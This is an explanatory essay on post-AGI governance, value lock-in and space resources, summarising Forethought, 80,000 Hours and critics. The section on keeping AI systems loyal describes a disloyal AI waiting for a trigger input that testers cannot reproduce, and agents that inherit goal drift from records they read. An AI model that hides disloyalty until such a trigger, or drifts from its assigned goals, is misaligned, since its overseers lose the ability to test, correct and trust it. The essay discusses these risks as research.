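# Post-AGI governance, value lock-in and space resources as thinly staffed research questions

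## What are the three questions, and why do they remain if AI is safe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Post-AGI governance concerns the rules and institutions of a society in which AI does most of the work. Most research on the dangers of AGI deals with the earlier problem of keeping it under human control. A smaller literature covers what people should do next if that succeeds. Three questions in that literature have drawn few researchers: what constitution a society run largely by AI should have, whether early decisions could permanently fix values or institutions, and who may own resources beyond Earth.

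Suppose a government has AI systems that outperform any human expert and obey every order. They fly its drones, assess its taxes and design its spacecraft. Somebody still has to decide whose orders count. If the president tells the army to clear a square and the supreme court forbids it, human soldiers can hesitate or refuse, and rulers have always had to take that into account. Obedient AI systems follow whatever chain of command their designers gave them. The cabinet therefore has to write one, and it is in effect the most important clause of a constitution.

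Another question is whether a later government can change that clause. The cabinet may promise a review in ten years, but by then somebody will already control the machines and may not want a review. Meanwhile, the engineers report that robotic mines on the asteroids would now be profitable. Nobody owns the asteroids, and present law is unclear about what a company may take from them. The government and its rivals can each take resources, negotiate or wait.

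Safe AI would not settle any of these questions by itself, and the answers depend on each other. Whoever controls the AI systems will decide how resources in space are used, and control of those resources may in turn determine who holds power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a country or company that took off-world resources first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance, without a war and without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms. A mistake about either control of AI or space resources would be worse if it were permanent, because the harm would continue indefinitely rather than end after, say, ten years.

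William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who works at the research organisation Forethought, complained in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that companies are building AGI with no vision of how people and trillions of AI systems would live together. He said he didn't have one either: "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

### Terms and assumptions

Researchers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists definitions based on occupations, psychological test batteries and economic impact. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. For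 governance, the exact threshold matters less than whether AI can replace tax inspectors, engineers and, when it controls robots, soldiers.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring that it reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

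An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that begins when AI systems do most AI research. On the trends MacAskill and Moorhouse cited in early 2025, the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the population of AI workers at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year, whereas the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4%. So once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort grows much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human deliberation would not speed up to match, which would leave people less time for each decision. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had moved ten times faster.

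Progress could be faster still if better AI finds better algorithms, which would yield better AI without new chips. For this to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of that at roughly even. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They note that frictions in finite systems usually bend such growth into an S-curve, and nobody knows when growth would slow in AI research. They also leave open the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Legislatures would then have time to adapt, and the questions about the chain of command and asteroids would be less urgent, though they would still need answers.

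Alignment means getting AI to do what its developers intend. Its failure could end in AI takeover, in which systems with goals of their own disempower the people who built them. Success still leaves open which developers' intentions AI should follow and what those developers ought to intend. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) considers these questions for a project that builds superintelligence. The project has to align the system with either a chain of command or a written constitution, and the most obvious default gives final authority to the project's own governing board. If superintelligent labour then becomes nearly the whole economy, that board will be close to a world government, perhaps without anyone having voted for it.

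Lock-in is an event after which a feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly now. Much of the writing on the three questions comes from longtermists, but people who don't share their view can still care about nearer-term issues such as who commands an automated army in 2040.

### Surviving and flourishing

The main argument that these questions deserve attention even if humanity avoids AI takeover comes from "Better Futures", a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. MacAskill wrote most of the series, including two essays with Fin Moorhouse. *Introducing Better Futures* separates two ways of improving the long-run future. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or takeover by AI with worthless goals. Flourishing is how good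 the future will be, on average, if no such loss occurs.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, turn the distinction into a small model. They give the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Because the future is worth very close to zero if we don't survive, its expected value is roughly S × F, where S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival.

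MacAskill's illustrative numbers are an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as feasible while leaving the threats unchanged would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the threats.

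The ratio equals the odds of surviving, S/(1−S), divided by F/(1−F), so flourishing is the larger problem exactly when S is greater than F. The first three rows below use numbers from the essays. The others apply the same formula to lower chances of survival.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from perfecting S | Gain from perfecting F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
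| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 8 points | 18 points | 2.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.5 |

F is the weakest estimate. Most people would score a world of peace, health and plenty far above 10%. MacAskill answers that such a world, although wonderful by present standards, might still fall far short of what is possible. He may be right, but the scale is odd because MacAskill and Trammell define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th centile of a person's own probability distribution over value, so the whole scale depends on a tail that nobody can check. Someone who thinks an ordinary decent future captures half of what is possible would be near the third row, where the two problems are about the same size.

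MacAskill and Trammell add a less obvious argument that worlds in need of rescue tend to have less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone's work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth about 1.9% on average instead of 10%. MacAskill and Trammell concede that the correlation could run the other way. If very efficient algorithms are possible, takeover is more likely, but the future is also worth more to whoever avoids it. They think the first effect is stronger but call the point debatable.

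The three questions all fall under flourishing, at least in part. A dictator with a loyal machine army might keep humanity alive indefinitely in a society worth very little, and a careless division of space could do comparable damage without a dictator. MacAskill thinks committing to a blueprint for utopia now would be a great mistake. He instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society from which a very good future is likely. That society would probably have low existential risk, many moral views, many open options and careful decision-making. Forethought stresses that the argument requires neither consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, nor a belief in objective moral facts.

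### If alignment fails

Many informed people would rank these questions below alignment. A constitution for obedient machines, or a treaty dividing the asteroids, is useless if the machines do not obey. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, just over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Alignment also has to be solved sooner, and people who could work on these questions could often work on alignment instead. On this view, the sensible course is to secure survival first and then let a rich, safe civilisation with AI advisers settle the rest. Whether the rest can wait for those advisers is disputed.

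MacAskill partly agrees. Replying to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he wrote that his argument about scale needs only a risk below 90%, since he puts F at 10% or less, but that it gets a lot weaker as the risk rises. The table shows this too. At a 20% chance of survival, flourishing is still the larger problem, but only by a factor of two, and that advantage disappears if alignment is slightly easier to make progress on. Someone with that outlook should work on alignment, which is consistent with the model.

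The objection goes too far in assuming that alignment will be settled before these questions arise. The people who align a superintelligence must give it a chain of command while they are aligning it, so at least the first question arises before anyone knows whether alignment has worked. The 2026 list of pressing problems from 80,000 Hours, which guides many careers in this area, reflects this difference. It puts both loss of control and extreme power concentration under core problems, and space governance under emerging priorities.

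### Comparing research questions

The usual test for choosing a problem in this literature weighs neglectedness and tractability as well as importance (or scale), since a problem can be enormous but hopeless. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit, which concerns the individual rather than the problem. In the quantitative form of the test, importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one more person brings. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate terms and gives the good that one more person does.

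Space shows how much the last factor matters. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* counts 400 to 500 people in the whole field and fewer than five working on its long-run version, though the count is probably some years old. One recruit enlarges the first group by about a quarter of one per cent and the second by at least a fifth. There are many space lawyers, constitutional scholars and students of autocracy, but the three questions are thinly staffed because few of these people ask what happens to their subject once AI does most of the work and decisions may last. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of military coups carried out with AI, which very few people study although many study autocracy.

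They estimate that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, multiplying these scores favours flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet they conclude only that the two are "in the same ballpark", which suggests that they don't much trust the multiplication either. They say that if the case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability.

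Others distrust the method more generally. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the headcount too much weight. An empty field may offer easy discoveries, but it also lacks supervisors, data and employers. *ITN 201* uses the allocation of space resources as an example of how the method goes wrong. An analyst points to the potential of many galaxies, notes that almost nobody is working on how to allocate them, and assumes that tractability falls within the normal range. But the work anyone can do today may address only a small part of that problem. The remedy is to score only that part, with its importance reduced to match.

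MacAskill and Trammell similarly suggest making these questions workable by working on small, present-day versions of them. For example, states are not yet seriously discussing who should own other solar systems, but they will soon have to decide what rights a company has over an asteroid it mines.

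## How could AI make values or institutions permanent?

Many rulers have wanted to create a political order that nobody could ever change, but none has succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed some reasons in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Rulers die, new generations replace the people they governed, no government can see everything its subjects do, and droughts or shortages upset its plans. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove all of these obstacles, but he is much less sure that it could remove the threat of attack by other states.

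Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and lock-in* (2022, rereleased by Forethought in 2023) gives the fullest argument that AI would make permanence possible. They claim that, given AGI, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they say little about whether anybody would. The argument requires AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

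### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if its outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with only a reduced set of outcomes still having more than a trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still being unable to predict the weather or the genes of people not yet born. This makes lock-in close to a fact about the world, so a person can be 50% confident that it has happened.

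Human extinction counts. So would the departure of colonising fleets in many directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

Global value lock-in worries them most. Powerful actors might at first end up adopting many different values. Once lock-in occurs, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers shorter periods if they last millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

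The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change, but this leaves unclear who must be unable to change them. For example, a government might build robot guards that dislike changes to the law, so that they never change it even though they could. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in only in terms of what is predictable. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that their definition doesn't distinguish someone who rashly imposes a first guess from a society that remains willing to change its mind but probably won't because it has thought for so long.

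MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he still uses the term "lock-in" but finds it awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas in the central cases the people in power could change course but don't. He also can't define it as a state that persists, because a society stuck in endless booms and busts keeps changing. If the United States rather than China became dominant after the creation of superintelligence, that could alter the value of the far future even if the US government later changed beyond recognition.

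MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He means effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that predictably change its expected value. A permanent rule about which side of the road to drive on would meet the first two conditions but not the third. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it gets the point across.

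### Storing values exactly

A written constitution records very little of what its drafters thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem raised by a new technology, and they didn't write down enough of their views to settle it. Finnveden and colleagues think people could in future store values in minds instead of texts. They could use whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. They could also use an AI system that spends a long time learning what an institution's founders meant, by discussing edge cases with them and keeping large records about them. Finnveden and colleagues expect this second method to be possible sooner. Later officials could then ask the emulation or AI system about new cases. The values could be as broad as democratic decision-making or as particular as reverence for one religion. A few values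 would be hard to preserve this way, such as a conviction that nothing should be locked in.

A digital mind is a file, and computers copy files exactly except when a hardware fault flips a bit. The basic remedy is to keep several copies and restore all of them to the majority version at regular intervals. Suppose there are three, each with a 1% chance of corruption per interval, independent of the others. The majority fails only if at least two go wrong in the same interval:

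3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, three have to fail in the same interval, and the risk drops to about 0.001%. Over 1,000 intervals, a single copy would almost certainly be lost, while three would have a 74% chance of surviving and five a 99% chance. Repair matters as much as copying, because without it each copy would be more likely corrupt than sound after about 69 intervals, and a majority vote would then be wrong more often than any single copy.

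When a reader asked for realistic numbers, Finnveden calculated how to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He assumed that computer memory has about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day, and that the copies are compared daily and each bit is reset to the majority value. A single copy of a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. Three copies would leave roughly a million errors in the petabyte, while five would preserve all of it with 99.99% probability. To guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, he put five copies at each of five sites, assuming that each site loses its data about once in three years and is replaced within a day. This takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for every file a civilisation produces but little for the few that hold its decision-makers' minds. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply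 electricity and spare parts.

These calculations assume that the copies' errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of each copy's 1% risk came from a cause that affected all three at once, such as a faulty update. The majority would then fail about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before, and no number of extra copies could bring the risk below 0.1%. If the copies shared every error, three would be no safer than one. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults. To guard against larger accidents, they propose spreading copies across the Earth, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. They regard this part of the argument as solid, and it is hard to disagree.

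### Keeping AI systems loyal

Stored values have an effect only if AI systems act on them, which assumes that alignment has been solved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only a relatively simple version of alignment, since human-level systems would be enough. A government that already dominated could take a slow and expensive approach to making them safe, because it could ban faster rivals. The systems' values would also only have to be close to the intended ones. For example, an AI system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge unusual cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to rule rather than a return to ordinary politics.

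Drift is harder to rule out, because error correction protects a program from random damage but not from changes caused by normal learning. An AI system that helps run a country has to learn new facts and habits. If its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, this learning may shift them. Its concepts may shift too, so that a law protecting "persons" comes to cover a different group.

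Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards meant to keep an institution stable even if individual AI systems drift. The institution could reset an AI worker to a tested state whenever its job didn't need a long memory. If the job did need one, fresher copies would supervise the worker. For a hard decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, brief them differently and have them debate it. It could also test systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Tests can't reproduce every situation, because a disloyal system could wait for an input that no tester can produce but that it would recognise at once, such as the factors of an enormous number. A supervisor would therefore have to step in whenever such an input appeared.

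Experiments on current AI agents give mixed evidence about whether they keep to an assigned goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift further from its goal when a long task demanded adaptation and put it under adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents running a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when the researchers first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. This is a problem for a supervisor that has to read the records of the system it is checking. Finnveden and colleagues had anticipated that testers might start to drift because of the information they were testing, and they rely on a few unaffected testers to raise the alarm.

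Shared errors also weaken votes among AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation is higher still between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Copies of one constitutional AI would be as closely related as models can be.

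Those studies measured mistakes about law, events and other matters of fact, and values might behave differently. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting would remove effectively random drift. If a bad argument exploited a weakness shared by every copy, most copies would vote for it.

An institution could respond by forbidding the arguments. Finnveden describes an arrangement in which most AI systems would stick to narrow jobs, a few would do engineering, and none would do anything that looked like ethics, though he adds that this seems like a bad idea. A still more cautious institution could avoid most surprises by giving up economic growth and new technology. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years. An institution that wants to keep thinking about ethics has less control over the conclusions it reaches. Finnveden and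 colleagues allow that all such institutions might converge on similar behaviour, whatever values they started with. If so, the claim that many different values can be locked in would be false for these institutions.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone has good reason to expect such stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values still change, and that software, which never dies, consistently rots. These examples show that immortality alone does not keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against the stability of an institution that stores a copy of its founding mind and resets its staff to match, since no city has been able to do that. But software rots mostly because everything around it changes, and a fixed constitution could fail for the same reason in a society that kept developing. Finnveden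 and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

### Revolt, disaster and attack

The rest of Finnveden and colleagues' argument concerns a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI systems whose alignment is stable, and tries to keep coercive power for as long as possible. They argue that nothing on Earth could overthrow such an institution.

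Coups usually need soldiers who join in or stand aside. If loyal machines staffed the army, the power stations and the ministries, human defections wouldn't matter much, and a general strike would stop nothing essential. An uprising would also have to escape surveillance, and in the extreme case the institution would assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues consider this affordable, but their case depends on AGI making the world much richer and on computation getting much cheaper, as it has by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the 2022 price they quote, about $10 an hour to rent hardware comparable to a human brain, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost some $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

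They also think that far less surveillance would be enough. The institution could probably let people say and do almost anything, as long as nobody built weapons of mass destruction, established a rival power or left for parts of space it didn't control. People might even be able to vote the system out, if its rules allowed that.

"AGI and Lock-In" argues that natural disasters pose little threat to an institution run by AI. It cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, but machines with nuclear power don't need plants. Biological pandemics wouldn't infect them. The Sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so an institution meant to last longer would have to reach other stars. It couldn't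 halt technology before that was possible, even if halting it might help keep the institution's values fixed.

The main outside threat Finnveden and colleagues recognise is an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger at first contact. The models they cite put the first sighting billions of years away. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever" is not at issue. He is right that this would not be forever, but a billion years under one regime would still be worth worrying about. Usable energy will also run out eventually. In the much nearer term, Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether an institution could keep its military dominance, because a hack that a decentralised world would survive might cripple a centralised one.

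Dominance is the condition most open to doubt. Hanson sees no convincing account of how one power would take over the world and finds it easy to imagine many immortals competing. Finnveden concedes that rivalry between powers could prevent lock-in. Karnofsky suggests that rivalry might end if the first state to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He adds that even endless competition might have a predictable result if the most aggressive and hardest-working digital populations displaced the rest. That would also be lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, even if nobody had wanted it.

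### A constitution enforced by AI

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill condenses the argument into a procedure. He imagines a single dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to keep some constitution indefinitely. It would:

1. align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI the power to enforce it;
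3. store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the enforcing systems still hold to their goals after years of learning.

In the second step, the AGI could run the country itself, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots would also have to stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. If the president ordered them to clear a square and the supreme court forbade it, the robots would refer the dispute to the AGI, whose interpretation would be final. A drafting error in the constitution's clause on public assemblies would last as long as the rest of the constitution.

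MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. The ghosts would know nothing about mobile phones, so someone would have to explain them before asking whether the police may search one, and that person could slant the answer. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues would brief several copies in different ways and let some copies advise on how to brief the others. This works better against a dishonest briefer than against a blind spot that every copy shares.

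One country could follow the procedure within its own borders. Two countries could use it for a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would uphold the terms. A state could also bind itself alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also hurt the state that made the commitment. States sometimes fight because neither can trust the other's promises. AI enforcement could remove that cause of war, but it would also prevent states from relenting.

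Such a constitution could still let some laws change. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. This would require much the same mechanisms as making a tyranny permanent.

### Other routes to permanence

Besides an enforced constitution, MacAskill describes other mechanisms that could operate without a founding document. Immortality is the simplest. Digital minds don't age, and an AI-driven boom in medicine might greatly extend human lives or end ageing. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. The example depends on these copies, because a single immortal ruler could still lose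 an argument or a war. But the copies might quarrel. Finnveden and colleagues warn that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person would pursue its own happiness.

People who did not want to live for ever could preserve their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences as well. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him sincerely would not need secret police. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If morality advances in the same way, a society that builds its present convictions into every new member may stop improving morally.

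Self-modification would let people make their own values permanent. A zealot might choose to remain certain that his religion is true, whatever evidence he later saw. Party members might make their loyalty irrevocable to prove that it was sincere, and others might follow under social pressure. Some preferences would also perpetuate themselves, since someone who chooses to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey has no motive to undo the change. If such people hold power for centuries, their private decisions become a problem for everyone else.

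MacAskill's remaining mechanisms work by removing disruption. One is technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it ever could. New inventions have often undone old regimes, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. After maturity there would be no more such surprises, and well before it, better forecasting would save rulers from many blunders. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime that already dominated could survive new inventions even before maturity, though it might have to choose between its values. A regime that valued keeping power, obeying its people and leaving their beliefs alone would have to give up one of the three if a new technology led the people to want it gone.

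Concentrated power removes competition, another source of change. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be unlikely to step down or to think hard and reform, because dictators need never hear opposing arguments or justify themselves to anyone. He also expects people who seize the world to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, and so to have worse values than someone picked at random. A benign world government would also lack outside rivals, and could become permanent without anybody planning it. Even if power remained divided, technology that favoured defence could make the division permanent.

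### Lock-in escape velocity

These mechanisms can be incomplete at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. During those years they find ways to secure their power for the next 20, and during those 20 they secure it for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

Suppose that a regime faces a 10% risk of falling in its first period and half the previous risk in each later one. Its chance of surviving for ever is

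0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the regime's chance of survival would shrink towards zero and it would eventually fall. It might still last a long time because the periods in MacAskill's schedule lengthen. It would have a 53% chance of surviving the first six, which total 630 years.

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending in each future period add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the total is 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which never exceeds 20%. The slower decline in the third row of the table is not enough.

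| Risk of falling in each period | Survives 5 periods | Survives 10 | Survives 50 | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10%, then half the previous risk each time | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, …) | 79% | 74% | 63% | 0% |
| Halving as above, but never below 0.1% | 82% | 81% | 78% | 0% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because some risks, such as a flaw in every copy of the founding AGI, might never go away. Even if the regime in that row eventually ends, it has about an 80% chance of surviving the first 20 periods. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, those 20 periods add up to more than ten million years.

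Nobody has evidence that a regime's risk would halve on schedule, but Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect some decline. A regime could spread the work of becoming stable over centuries and learn from experience how to build steadier AI. It would not have to decide at the outset which values to keep. Rulers would also have a selfish motive to begin. If AI caused centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, they might need surveillance and constant vetting of AI systems to live out their natural lives in safety. Once those measures were in place, making the regime more stable might take little extra effort.

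In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes how entrenchment can grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws or values, without ever having had a grand plan. He thinks a short pause for reflection could grow longer in the same way, with better results. The point of no return could come long before anyone has a machine that can enforce a constitution, and MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have passed it. Their liberal principles have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on those principles, the principles could last as long as civilisation does.

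## How likely is permanent lock-in, and what evidence bears on it?

If Finnveden and colleagues are right, AGI would make it possible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years. The case for working on lock-in usually also requires that lock-in is likely and that people today can tell which actions would make it better or worse. Neither follows from lock-in being possible. A society could have the means to build an AGI-based institution that preserves its values and never do it. Even if lock-in were nearly certain, people might not know which laws or treaties would improve the result.

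### Do the effects of present actions wash out?

According to the "wash-out" objection, nearly everything people can do now will matter less as time passes, as is true of most political events. An election may change the next decade a good deal and the next century a little, but have no foreseeable effect on the next ten thousand years. Those who raise the objection often make an exception for human extinction, which would last. They conclude that anyone who cares about the far future should try to prevent extinction rather than improve the future that follows.

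The strength of the objection depends on how often later events cancel the effects of earlier ones. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) built two simple models in which it gets harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic prevention might avert an existential catastrophe, but some later event could wipe out the difference it made.

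Suppose a reform improves an institution, and each century there is a 1% chance that something undoes the improvement. It will last 100 centuries on average, and its chance of lasting a million years is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. If there is also a 1% chance that the improvement becomes fixed for a billion years, the average rises to about 100,000 centuries, and 99.9% of that comes from the chance of its becoming fixed. A one-in-a-trillion chance would add almost nothing. Tarsney's conclusions are mixed for a similar reason. The longtermist case looks robust to someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind betting on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on such bets.

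In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies that the chance of permanence is not minuscule. He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux but denies that it must remain so, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always settles. Death, imperfect inheritance of values, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept civilisation changing, and advanced AI could remove all of them.

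Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes an earlier form of this argument from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which compares society to molten glass that may soon set. The post identifies three claims as contentious: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. MacAskill's newer argument relies less on the third claim because it appeals to technologies that no past society had.

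He also argues that human extinction would probably not leave our part of the cosmos empty forever. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, the region would have a 25% chance of staying empty. If the replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears. Anyone who thinks it is worth more must predict that human civilisation would be better than its replacements.

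AI takeover raises the same problem more sharply. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so the far future would not be empty. Anyone who opposes takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but not one about whether American or Chinese hegemony would be better.

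This argument works against people who want to prevent AI takeover for long-term reasons but say that the quality of civilisations is unpredictable, because they have to give up one of those positions. It doesn't work against more thorough sceptics, such as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. He argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years ahead. He includes even preventing nuclear war or human extinction. A sceptic of this kind can still oppose AI takeover because it would harm people alive now.

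There is also a position between the two. A person could be fairly confident that machines with arbitrary goals would create a worse civilisation than people would, but have no idea which great power would create the better one. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures probably differ enormously in value too. That makes the right one more important to pick but no easier to recognise. His reply makes a good case that effects could last, but a weaker one that anyone can predict their direction.

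### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so it falls as the future becomes easier to predict. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

The estimate is compatible with a one-in-three chance of lock-in, but also with no chance of anything most people would call lock-in. Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is 50², or 2,500, and cutting it by a third leaves about 1,667. That reduction could reflect a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that they leave the odds unchanged. It could equally reflect certainty that events will shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction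 or the other, without settling the matter.

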